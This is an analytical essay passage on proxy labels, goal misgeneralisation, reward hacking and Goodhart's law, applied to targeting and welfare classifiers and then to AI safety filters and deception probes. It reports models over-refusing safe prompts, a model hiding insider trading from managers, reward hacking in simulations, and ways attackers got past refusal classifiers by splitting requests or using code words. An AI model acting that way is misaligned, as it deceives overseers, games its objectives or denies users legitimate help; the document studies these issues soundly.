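The best-known demonstration of goal misgeneralisation uses the video game CoinRun, in which a character starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues (2022) used reinforcement learning to train programs, called agents, which try out actions and receive a numerical reward for good results. The agents earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else.

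In every training level, the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall. The researchers then moved it to random places, and the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The reward had been correct throughout training, but "get the coin" and "go right" had always led to the same behaviour. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, so it had apparently learned to move right rather than to find the wall.

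Later work shows how easily a test can make this fault look like partial success. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, and the agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent did not seek the coin out, so it was probably picking up most coins because they lay in its path. Similarly, the model could identify 60 of the town's 70 offenders from the membership list, although it had learned nothing about the acts.

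Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour, but the share needed varies between games. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) ran similar experiments in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, including one in which a simulated mouse looks for cheese that usually lies in the corner of a maze. They call a level "distinguishing" if pursuing the proxy goal there can give a poor result on the true goal. Under ordinary training, the fault persisted in two of their three games until about 10% of levels were distinguishing, while 1% was enough in the third.

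They also prove that a few such levels may not help. Suppose the best possible score is 1, a share α of training levels are distinguishing, and training stops once the agent's average score is within ε of the best possible. An agent that always pursues the proxy loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α. If α is no larger than ε, training can stop while the agent still pursues the proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did better with methods that search for levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. In the cheese maze, these methods worked when only 1% of levels were distinguishing.

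When two rules fit the training data equally well, it is hard to predict which one a system will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, and shape usually mattered more than colour. They also found that preferences learned early in training could survive a later stage with a different goal. These are toy settings, but they give no reason to expect a model to learn the rule that a lawyer would find natural.

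Applying the idea of goal misgeneralization to a classifier takes some care, because a classifier sorts records and doesn't pursue a goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a definition that covers any learning system and does not require it to have desires. But Langosco and colleagues think it is difficult to separate a system's goals from its capabilities outside reinforcement learning. The part that clearly applies to classifiers is that two rules can perform equally well on the training data and differently elsewhere.

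### When every confirmed fighter is a member

Suppose the organisation in the town is an armed group, the prohibited acts are attacks, and the developers now have evidence about the attacks themselves. Their training data contain 50 residents who took part, all members, and 500 who did not, all non-members. Every label is correct. The rules "flag people who took part" and "flag members" both fit all 550 cases.

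A model that learns the membership rule will flag all 200 members, including the 140 who did nothing. The developers got the same list when they trained on membership, but here they should keep the label and add cases where the two rules disagree.

| Added case | Correct label | Rule that the case counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Another member who took part | Took part | None |
| Another outsider who did not | Did not take part | None |
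| Member who only kept the accounts | Did not take part | Flag every member |
| Outsider who planted a bomb for money | Took part | Flag only members |
| Member who gave up fighting last year | Not taking part now | Flag anyone who has ever fought |

Adding thousands of cases like those in the first two rows would not break the tie, even if it made the data set look more impressive. The last row matters because the legal tests have time limits, and a model trained on a file of past fighters cannot learn when someone stopped fighting.

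Random sampling finds few of the useful cases. Only 150 of the 10,000 residents are either members who did not take part or outsiders who did, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 15. The membership rule would be right about the other 985, and developers satisfied with 98% accuracy would have no reason to look further. If investigators instead checked 100 members, they would find about 70 who had not taken part. The ten outsiders who did are much harder to find, and investigators would probably have to start from the attacks and trace who took part.

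Some data scientists already look for such cases by hand. Those whom Guerdan and colleagues interviewed tried to "poke holes" in their label definitions by finding people whom a definition put in the wrong group. They considered this necessary but not sufficient to show that a label was valid.

SKYNET may have had such a tie. Even if the labels of all seven known couriers were correct, "carries messages" and "travels like a courier" fitted them equally well. Someone who fits only the second rule, such as a journalist who reports on armed groups, would distinguish the two, but a random sample of 100,000 Pakistani phones would include very few such people. The analysts later added less reliable labels, which also created a risk of misspecification.

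A written rule can also help. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) describes language models trained on examples that fit several rules, and uses a description of the intended task as an extra training signal to favour the right rule. For a model that reads case files, developers could similarly specify that membership alone is not participation. This would help only if the files describe what people did.

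### A stated objective as evidence

Adding cases works when developers know which rules are tied. *Inverse Reward Design* deals with situations that nobody anticipated. In its main example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. The engineer's reward function works on test maps of dirt and grass. The robot then encounters lava, for which the function has no sensible value, and may drive straight into it.

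Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose that the robot should treat Alice's reward as evidence of what she wants instead of as the definition. They assume that she probably chose a reward that worked well where she tested it:

P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour that the stated reward produces in training)

β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each possible true reward is, given the one Alice chose. A reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it would have led to the same behaviour on maps without lava, so Alice's choice doesn't favour either. The robot remains uncertain, and a cautious planner picks the route whose worst plausible result is best. In simulations, robots that reasoned this way avoided lava much more reliably than robots that took the stated reward literally.

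The same reasoning applies to the group's accountant, a kind of person absent from the training data. Suppose the label could mean "act against members" or "act against people who take part", and the training cases leave both readings equally likely. Acting against him would be worth 1 on the membership reading and would do 10 units of harm on the participation reading. Doing nothing is worth 0.

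- Average value of acting: 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 10 = −4.5
- Worst case: −10

Doing nothing is better on either measure. But a classifier that had learned the membership rule would give the accountant a high score, because the score measures confidence under that rule and doesn't account for uncertainty about whether the rule is the right one.

Whether an uncertain robot does nothing depends not only on the mathematics but also on the reference point that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had to choose for comparing risky actions. One option makes the robot stay where it is when it is very uncertain, but a reference based on its behaviour in training performed best in their tests. For decisions about people, the law often supplies the reference point, as when it presumes that a person is a civilian or is innocent. The reference point is less clear for benefits, because doing nothing could mean continuing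 a payment or never starting one. If officials stop a parent's childcare allowance while they resolve their doubts, their uncertainty harms the parent.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that this caution would make their robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as lava. Similarly, an army that used the method would fail to act against fighters who were unlike earlier ones. The method also did worse when a classifier first sorted the terrain into dirt, grass and target. Alice's reward then applied to the classifier's categories instead of the raw measurements, which made it harder for the robot to work out what she might have wanted and how unsure to be about it. An agency that first sorted phone users into "courier" and "ordinary" might also find it hard to tell that a journalist was an unfamiliar case.

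A further assumption is that Alice knows what she wants, even if she has failed to write it down. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, states the assumption that the designer implicitly knows the true reward. If so, the sensible response to uncertainty is to ask her. An agency that has flagged the accountant could likewise ask its lawyers, if someone notices that his case is unfamiliar.

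### Who fills the gaps

Even a more careful designer would leave gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that misspecification is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", for much the same reasons that contracts are incomplete. Nobody can foresee every situation, writing terms for all the foreseeable ones costs too much, and some facts cannot go into a contract because no court could verify them. Hidden conduct is one such fact. An employer who cannot verify effort may pay for hours at a desk instead, much as an agency that cannot observe attacks uses phone calls.

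Contracts work despite their gaps because courts and social norms supply the missing terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a worker who earns a fixed sum for each box she carries across a room. If a vase appears in her path, she walks around it, though her contract does not mention vases. She knows she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. A robot rewarded for moving boxes and not penalized for breaking things would knock the vase over.

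A classifier has no implied terms. A person listing a commander's associates might leave out his doctor because that person understands what the list is for. People don't always make such distinctions, and one American unit in Afghanistan treated a suspect's companions as guilty. But if the training label "associate" includes the doctor, the classifier learns to match that label. People therefore have to interpret the category when they define the label, review a flag or hear an appeal.

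Each of these has failed in the cases so far. Officers who spent 20 seconds on a name had little time to interpret the rule, and deportees who had no right to a hearing could not ask anyone else to interpret it. Courts can interpret a rule properly, but a case may take years to reach them, as Deanna Amato's did. A court can order money returned but cannot undo an air strike, so the interpretation has to happen before the strike.

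Language models are somewhat different, because developers can give them rules in words. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) show how much such rules leave open to interpretation. They told GPT-4 that it was operating a lift during a lockdown for a deadly virus, under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let people come to harm. GPT-4 locked a couple in the lift for their own safety.

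To reduce such surprises, He and colleagues borrow two practices from law. They rewrite rules that interpreters read differently, and they prescribe a method of interpretation. On 5,000 real scenarios, both practices made a panel of interpreters agree more often. But a panel could still agree on a wrong interpretation, such as that "Hamas operative" includes civil defence workers.

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that law should supply some of the content of a system's objectives, as well as methods for interpreting them. For a category defined by conduct, developers would start from the legal test instead of whichever label was available. This would expose a mismatch between the label and the test early, perhaps before anyone trained a model, but it would not add the missing information about conduct to the data.

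Researchers have begun to check how well legal labels measure what lawyers care about. *Charge as a Construct-Validity Factor in Chinese Legal Case Retrieval* (2026) uses tests that control for the criminal charge to audit three benchmarks for software that searches Chinese judgments for similar cases. Software could score well on such a benchmark by matching charges, even if it missed differences in what the defendants did.

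### When there is no single true objective

Nobody disputes that the player in CoinRun should get the coin, but lawyers disagree about whether an armed group's regular bomb-maker is a lawful target, because the Red Cross test and the American manual treat him differently. A model that follows one definition perfectly will be wrong about him under the other, and no amount of data about his conduct will settle which definition is right.

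New kinds of conduct add to the uncertainty. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026) examines how the requirement that an act directly cause harm applies to civilians who use AI to carry out cyber operations. Inverse reward design can represent uncertainty about the definition as several possible objectives, but asking the designer will not resolve it if she has no authority to settle the definition.

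Sometimes an official decision partly determines who is in the category. Officials who decide whether two people live "as a couple", for example, must weigh facts that may support different answers, and their decision has legal effect. Such a decision can still be mistaken, which is why appeals exist. Similarly, a court's verdict makes someone a convicted offender even if he did not commit the offence. Amsterdam's model learned from caseworkers' judgements of this kind, so it could be wrong even when it agreed with them.

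A more basic difficulty arises when the features contain no trace of the act. The CoinRun agent could see the coin, and the agents that Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained could see the cheese. But if a fighter and a cook in the same armed group have identical phone records, a classifier must give both men the same score. Given correct labels for many such men, a quarter of whom fight, it can learn to give each a score of 25%. That score is more accurate than 95%, but it cannot be used to pick out the fighters. For the same reason, adding distinguishing cases or searching for them more cleverly will not help. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is reliable in distinguishing cases, and an agency has such a reward only if it can find out who fights.

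Finally, the people who run a system may want the wider label. A designer like Alice does not want her robot to drive into lava, but a minister who has promised savings may be content with a method that finds too many debts, and a commander who needs more targets may prefer a broader definition of "operative". In these cases the system does what its operators want and harms other people. Inverse reward design would not protect those people, because a system that correctly inferred its operators' wishes would apply the wide label more faithfully.

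### Whether these are failures of alignment

An alignment researcher could reply that these are failures of institutions. On this view, alignment means getting a system to do what its operators intend, and if they intend something unlawful, the remedy should come from courts, parliaments and military discipline. This view has the advantage of blaming people who can be held responsible. Robodebt used no machine learning, and describing it as a misaligned algorithm would distract attention from the officials who approved it.

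Many alignment researchers define alignment more broadly. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield include the interests of other people a system affects, and they classify unfair algorithms as an alignment problem. They also accept that combining people's values requires collective judgement, so any objective will be misaligned with somebody's values. Kolt and colleagues treat the choice of what a system should do as half of the problem, and they object that companies currently make most of that choice. Under these definitions, a system that breaks the law to serve its operator is misaligned.

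The narrower definition is clearer, but it leaves more for other fields to explain. It covers a team that wanted to find fighters and accidentally got a membership detector, but not a commander who chose one, even though the two detectors may produce the same list of names. Outsiders who see only the list cannot tell which happened, and an operator has an obvious reason to describe a choice as an accident.

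The reply also does not address records that contain no trace of the act. These records limit what anyone can infer, however good the institution or the training method. The institution fails later, if officials know of this limit and still use the score as a finding.

The reply is most convincing where officials already knew of the possible problems that a better-designed system would have flagged. Officials went ahead with Robodebt's averaging after government lawyers first doubted that it was legal, when a robot built on inverse reward design would have stopped or asked for instructions.

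## What happens to the label under selection, targets and gaming

The membership list in the town of 10,000 was wrong about 140 people before anyone relied on it, when nobody was trying to stay off it and no official had a reason to make it longer. Once an agency acts on a score, it picks out unusual people, some of those people change their behaviour, and its staff may have targets to meet. Any of these can make the label an even less accurate guide to conduct, so earlier tests may overstate how well the score works in use.

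### Four forms of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which a measure can stop tracking a goal when people optimize for it. It starts with a decision-maker who cannot observe the goal and accepts every case whose measure exceeds a threshold, much as an agency flags people.

The regressional form arises because selecting high values on an imperfect measure selects for error as well as for the quantity being measured. Suppose a benefits agency ranks claims by the gap between the earnings a claimant declared and the earnings an employer reported. Part of each gap comes from a real overpayment and part from faulty records, so the largest gaps tend to contain unusually large errors.

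If the score is the truth plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with mean zero, then

average truth at score s = s × (variance of truth) / (variance of truth + variance of noise)

With equal variances this is s/2, so people with a score of 4 have an average true value of 2 and average noise of 2, even though the noise averages zero across the whole population. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as the easiest form to overcome, because anyone who knows the variances can use Bayes' rule to correct the scores. But halving every score doesn't change the ranking, so an agency that flags a fixed number of people would still flag the same ones.

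The forum post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* questions whether the original law was about this effect. The doubt is reasonable for normally distributed noise, since a higher score still means a higher true value on average. But El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on how common very large errors are. Over-optimising the measure may be useless for the goal, which they call the weak form of the law, or harmful to it, which they call the strong form. Long-tailed errors make harm more likely.

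A hypothetical case shows how large errors can dominate. Suppose one file in 1,000 has an error with a standard deviation of 10 instead of the usual 1, perhaps because the software merged two people's records.

| Score | Average truth with normal error | Average truth with one unreliable file in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 0.1 |

The unreliable files have little effect at a score of 4, but they make up nearly all the files with a score of 8. An agency that raised its threshold from 4 to 8 to avoid false alarms would select people who barely differ from the average.

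In the extremal form of Goodhart's law, a relationship that holds for ordinary cases fails for extreme ones. Among ordinary Pakistani phone users, those who travel more like couriers may well be more likely to be couriers. But one of SKYNET's top scores probably belonged to a journalist who travelled to the same cities as couriers for his work. *Embedded Agency* describes this form as harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply.

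The causal form arises when the decision-maker's action breaks the relationship. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of someone who uses wind speeds to decide where to build windmills, then builds so many that they change the wind. In Chicago, police suggested that officers had searched the Strategic Subject List for suspects after shootings. If so, being on the list made a person more likely to be arrested regardless of what they had done, so later arrests became weaker evidence that the list had picked the right people.

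The adversarial form involves somebody else with different aims, such as a fighter who swaps SIM cards so that analysts lose track of him.

Regressional and extremal errors require only a threshold, so they can affect a classifier that never changes. Causal errors also require the agency to intervene, and adversarial errors require another person to respond.

### Three results about optimising a proxy

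Alignment researchers have proved results about agents that search for high-reward behaviour. In this work, a policy is a rule for what to do in each situation.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, and the robot's objective includes only some of the attributes. In their example, the designer of a content recommender cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100.

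If all four values start at 5, the total is 20. If the objective includes only revenue and engagement, and no value can fall below zero, the system will push those two up to about 7.1 each and the others down to zero. Its score on that objective rises from 10 to 14.1, while the total the designer cares about falls from 20 to 14.1.

Their main theorem gives conditions under which optimising any such incomplete objective eventually lowers the person's utility below any given level. The conditions are that moving the world too far in any direction leads to something impossible or undesirable, and that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. They tend to hold when each further gain in an attribute is worth less or takes more resources. The harm comes from moving resources, which a fixed classifier does not do, but a welfare agency could do so by shifting staff from checking evidence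 to sending debt notices because only recovered money counts.

The theorem also assumes that nobody intervenes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the person gains if the robot can hold every omitted attribute constant. The person can also gain by changing the objective regularly, as long as the robot wastes no resources and works slowly enough for the person to keep up.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, study when a proxy is safe to optimise. They call a proxy hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true objective. Suppose a robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. A proxy that gives a reward of 1 each for the attic and the bedroom, and nothing for the kitchen, is incomplete but unhackable, because it never prefers a worse set of rooms. A proxy that rewards only the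 attic is hackable, because it favours cleaning only the attic over cleaning both other rooms.

Counting members is a hackable proxy for finding offenders in the town. A list of the 140 innocent members has a higher count than a list of the 60 who committed the acts, but it contains no offenders.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent can choose any policy, including partly random ones, an unhackable proxy must rank all policies exactly as the true objective does. The only exceptions are trivial cases in which either the proxy or the true objective treats every policy as equally good. If the agent can choose from only finitely many policies, a less exact proxy can still be unhackable. This easier case includes an official who chooses between three fixed thresholds, though somebody still has to check that the proxy ranks the three correctly.

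The definition is strict, as they acknowledge. It counts a proxy as hackable even if an optimiser would be very unlikely to find the bad policy, so a hackable proxy may never be hacked.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a less demanding definition. It requires only that the proxy correlate with the true reward in the situations produced by a base policy, such as the way people ordinarily drive. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy leads to less true reward than the base policy gets. In a traffic simulation, average speed is a good proxy for short journeys as long as people drive normally. When the researchers trained self-driving cars to maximise average speed, the cars blocked the slip roads. Traffic on the motorway then flowed freely, while everyone trying to join it waited indefinitely.

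Their remedy penalises a policy for departing from the base policy. It rests on a theorem in which r is the correlation, χ² measures how much the mix of situations and actions has changed, and both gains are in standard deviations:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Suppose r is 0.8 and a new policy raises the proxy by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the true reward must rise by at least half a standard deviation. If χ² is 4, the lower bound is negative, so the theorem does not guarantee any improvement.

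Laidlaw and colleagues tested the remedy in several simulations. The table gives median true rewards for three of them. Numbers closer to zero are better.

| Simulation | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |

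The penalty prevented the collapse in all three simulations, though it gained little in the pandemic one. It had to apply to the situations the policy reached as well as to its actions. In the insulin simulation, doses slightly smaller than the base policy's eventually took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range.

These results use the best penalty strength for each simulation. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, object that the earlier researchers chose the strength using the true reward, which nobody would have in practice. They also consider the guarantee weak in the worst case, and get better worst-case results by training against the least favourable true reward that fits the correlation. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reports that in many runs in small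 grid worlds, no penalty strength would have ranked the intended policy above both the cautious starting policy and the one that hacked the reward.

The inequality of Laidlaw and colleagues also applies when an agency looks only at its highest scorers, because this changes its mix of cases. If the agency flags a share p of the population, χ² is 1/p − 1. With normally distributed scores, the theorem guarantees that the top 10% have above-average true values only if the correlation exceeds 0.81. The threshold rises to 0.96 for the top 1% and 0.994 for the top 0.1%. SKYNET's analysts looked at the top 500 of 55 million phones, or about one in 110,000.

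This is a worst case, which allows for errors concentrated among the highest scorers. If the noise were independent and normal, any positive correlation would be enough. But an agency that has measured only the overall correlation cannot tell which case it is in.

The results of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell and of Skalse and colleagues do not apply to a single fixed classifier, because no optimiser is searching for a higher reward. But managers who compare thresholds, definitions and versions of a model, and keep whichever produces the best figures, are optimising the proxy themselves.

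### The people who receive the scores

People who know how a score works may change the data it uses. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game. One player publishes a classifier. The other sees it and changes his features if acceptance is worth more to him than the money or effort the change takes. In the paper's example, a school admits children whose parents own many books, because such children tend to do well. Parents who know this can get their children admitted by filling an attic with books that nobody reads.

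The school can anticipate this. If 100 books are a good sign and parents will buy up to 50 more, the school can require 150. Families who started with fewer than 100 won't reach 150, so the rule sorts families correctly again, but a family with 100 well-read books now has to buy 50 useless ones. Hardt and colleagues found efficient methods for designing such rules when the costs have a simple structure, and proved that the general problem is computationally hard. They doubt that secrecy is a lasting solution, since information leaks and people can learn a rule from its decisions. Their game ends after one round, but *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025) points out that people and institutions usually keep adapting to each other.

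*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) distinguishes two ways people change their features to suit a rule. The change is improvement if it increases what the rule is meant to detect, and gaming if it affects only the prediction. Suppose an employer favours programmers who contribute to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better programmers, the rule encourages improvement. If good programmers simply tend to contribute more, a weak programmer can start contributing and raise their score without getting better at the job, which is gaming.

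Data on who contributes and who is skilled may fit both explanations. Miller and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, a reliable method for designing rules that encourage improvement could also be used to work out which variables cause which. Designing such rules is therefore at least as hard as identifying the causes, which often can't be done from observational data alone.

When a proxy scores people by their associations, lowering the score may or may not involve a change in conduct. If a man phones a commander because he already fights for him, hiding the calls lowers his score without changing his conduct. If the commander is using the calls to recruit him, ending them might keep him out of the fighting. A sister who has never taken part in the fighting has no conduct to change, so she can lower her score only by avoiding her brother. A fighter's score falls as much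 when he buys a new phone as when he gives up fighting, and buying the phone is usually easier.

Miller and colleagues construct an exception in which a rule uses only an effect of what it is meant to detect and still encourages improvement, because changing the cause and the effect together is easier than changing the effect alone. For example, a fighter who cannot avoid his commander while he stays in the group might leave it to get off the list. But the agency could rely on this only if it knew a good deal about his options.

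Dedicated participants often have the most to gain from evasion and the most practice at it. Suppose the authorities found the town's 200 members through their phone contacts, and half of the 60 who committed the acts switch to messages on paper. Only a tenth of the other 140 change their habits, because the rest don't know about the list or don't want to give up their friends. The list now has 156 people, 30 of whom committed the acts. Its precision has fallen from 30% to 19%, and its recall from 86% to 43%.

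A feature is harder to game if the conduct itself requires it. People who plan an attack together, for example, have to communicate. Hardt and colleagues make a similar point about spam: a spammer who removes the link to harmful software from a message defeats the message's purpose. General contact with members of a group is a poor feature because a bomb-planter can avoid most of it, while a member's doctor or sister often cannot.

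### The people who operate the system

An agency can also give its own staff a reason to exploit the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant discuss the cobra effect, named after a story from colonial India in which British officials paid for dead cobras and some people started breeding them. Staff with a quota of targets, arrests or debts have a similar incentive. They can meet the quota by looking harder for people who belong to the category, but lowering the threshold or widening the definition is quicker.

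In the invented case below, a unit has ranked a population by score, and its quota rises from 1,000 names to 5,000. The last column uses a wider definition that also counts "associates". On each list, four-fifths of the people who did not take part are associates.

| Quota | Took part | Did not | Precision for taking part | Precision under the wider definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 90% | 98% |
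| 3,000 | 1,800 | 1,200 | 60% | 92% |
| 5,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 40% | 88% |

The unit meets its quota every time. If it only lowers the threshold, an honest audit will show that precision has fallen to 40%. If it also widens the definition, it can report 88% precision, close to the original 90%, even though 3,000 people on the list did not take part. Officers described both changes in their testimony about Lavender.

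A quota also discourages staff from correcting mistakes, because an analyst who clears one person has to find another. Police who must make more arrests can turn to minor offences. Robodebt's promised savings gave officials a reason to prefer a method that found more debts. These cases fit the argument but do not isolate the effect of a target, since the officials also had other motives and pressures.

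A manager could fairly reply that an agency with no targets may do very little, and that something has to be counted. But the figures in the table come from counting names. If the agency had counted only people whom independent evidence had shown to have taken part, the total would have stopped at 2,000 however long the list became, unless the staff could also influence the evidence.

### When decisions create the next labels

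A flagged person usually gets more attention from the authorities, which produces more records. A model retrained on those records will then rate that person as riskier, even if nobody's behaviour has changed.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the same process for neighbourhoods. Each day an officer visits one of two areas, chosen with probability proportional to its recorded crimes. Any crime the officer discovers is added to the records, which makes another visit to that area more likely. The model assumes, in the police's favour, that officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go.

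If both areas have the same crime rate, no one can learn this from the records, however long they are kept. The long-run share of patrols is random and depends on the starting records. North and South have equal offending, but North began with 60 arrests and South with 20. Under this model, North would end up with about 75% of the patrols on average, and usually between 65% and 85%, so the original imbalance would tend to last.

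If crime rates differ at all between two areas, the model eventually sends every patrol to one of them. In an example from Ensign and colleagues, the rates are 10% and 11%, and the second area ends up with all the patrols, though the first should get about 48%.

This would take a very long time. In a rough calculation with the same model, where each area starts with 100 recorded crimes, the first area still receives about 30% of patrols after another 1.4 million crimes are recorded. A real police department would change its methods long before then. The more practical worry is that the system keeps whatever imbalance it started with and slowly adds to it.

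Residents' crime reports can reduce the effect, because they come even from places the police do not visit. The next table applies Ensign and colleagues' formula to the same two areas, assuming that residents also report crime at the true rates.

| Weight given to residents' reports | Long-run share of patrols in the 10% area |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 38% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 100% | 48% |

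Giving reports even a small weight prevents the complete collapse, and giving them equal weight brings the share close to the correct value. Some distortion remains as long as the system also learns from what officers discover.

Simulations using real cities' data give similar results. Ensign and colleagues describe a study in which Lum and Isaac applied the algorithm of PredPol, a commercial system, to drug crime in Oakland. Lum and Isaac compared its predictions with estimates of drug use from public health data, and found that it kept sending police back to the same neighbourhoods. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) simulates Baltimore and finds that patrols were less evenly spread across neighbourhoods after about a year than on the first day. Both results depend on assumptions about where crime really occurs and how police respond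 to the predictions.

Residents' reports are also least useful for some of the conduct that agencies most want to find. A burglary victim may call the police, but drug use and undeclared earnings often leave no one with a loss to report. For such conduct, most new labels are about people the agency has already decided to watch.

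## The same gap in labels used to train and monitor AI models

Companies that build language models also try to detect conduct, such as a user seeking help with an attack, a model lying, or a model only appearing to do a task properly. Ordinary logs don't show whether these things happened, so developers train on proxy labels.

| Conduct that matters | What developers record | What a system can learn instead |
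|---|---|---|
| A user asks for help that would enable serious harm | Requests that people or other models marked as harmful | Alarming topics and words |
| A model says something it believes to be false in order to mislead | Answers given under an instruction to lie | Text about deception, or the instruction itself |
| A model does a task well | A grader's rating or a test result | Whatever the grader rewards |

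### Harmful requests

Whether a request is harmful depends on what the answer would enable someone to do. A filter trained on examples may instead learn which words usually appear in harmful requests. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) was an early test for this fault. It contains 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program), and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 22%. Röttger and colleagues attributed these refusals to "lexical overfitting", in which a model responds to particular words rather than the meaning of the sentence.

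A test of refusals needs safe prompts as well as harmful ones, because a model that refused everything would never miss a harmful request. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) has 80,000 prompts that look harmful but are meant to be safe, and a smaller set of toxic prompts. Models that refused more of the toxic prompts generally refused more of the safe ones too. The benchmark's safety labels are also a proxy, because a panel of language models voted on whether each prompt was safe. If those models shared a mistake, the benchmark would treat it as correct.

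Later filters reduced both errors at once. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic began with written rules about what to allow and what to block. The rules allow recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. A language model then wrote training examples of both allowed and blocked content, so the topic alone did not reliably predict the label. In a test with 10,000 machine-written attempts to get round the safeguards, the success rate fell from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. When Anthropic invited the public to try, four of 339 participants still got through all eight levels of the challenge.

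Some attacks worked because the filters judged questions and answers separately. An attacker could split a dangerous request into harmless-looking pieces scattered through a computer program, or get the model to use innocent code words for chemicals. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore judges each answer in the context of the whole conversation, which comes closer to judging the answer by what it would enable. The new system refused 0.05% of real traffic, and testers found one serious weakness in 1,700 hours of attempts.

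Even a refusal rate of 0.05% means 5,000 refusals in 10 million conversations. If users sought dangerous help in 100 of those conversations and the system refused all 100, 98% of its refusals would still be mistakes. A company can accept that error rate when a mistake leaves a question unanswered, but it could not reasonably report all 5,000 users to the police.

If a nurse and a poisoner ask about a lethal dose in identical words, a filter must treat them alike, just as a classifier must treat a fighter and a cook alike if their phone records are identical.

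### Deception

A false answer may be an honest mistake, and an actor who speaks false lines isn't lying. To label a model's answer as a lie, a researcher needs to know what the model believed and whether it was trying to mislead.

A linear probe can be used to look for lies in a model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds the results into a score. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained probes on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B. One training set contained simple factual statements, with an instruction to be either honest or dishonest. They tested the probes on more realistic cases, including a model that hid insider trading from its managers. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, a probe caught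 95–99% of the deceptive responses.

Ordinary chat is an easy comparison, as random phone owners were for SKYNET, because few ordinary chats involve a model honestly summarising a fraud trial or writing dialogue for a con man. A probe that had learned to recognise text about deception could distinguish deceptive responses from ordinary chat but wrongly flag these cases. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues considered probes promising but not yet good enough to be a robust defence.

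*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) is a wider test, with 72,863 lies and honest answers from four models. Its examples vary in why the model lied and what the lie was about. Existing detectors consistently missed some kinds of lie, especially when the transcript alone didn't show whether the model had lied.

The labels may be harder to improve than the probes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack the reliably labelled examples they need to judge a detector. A model that lies on instruction may be closer to acting than deceiving. A model that gives a false answer unprompted may not hold a stable belief on the subject, since rewording the question may change its answer. Researchers can ask the model what it believes, but then they need to know whether that answer is honest.

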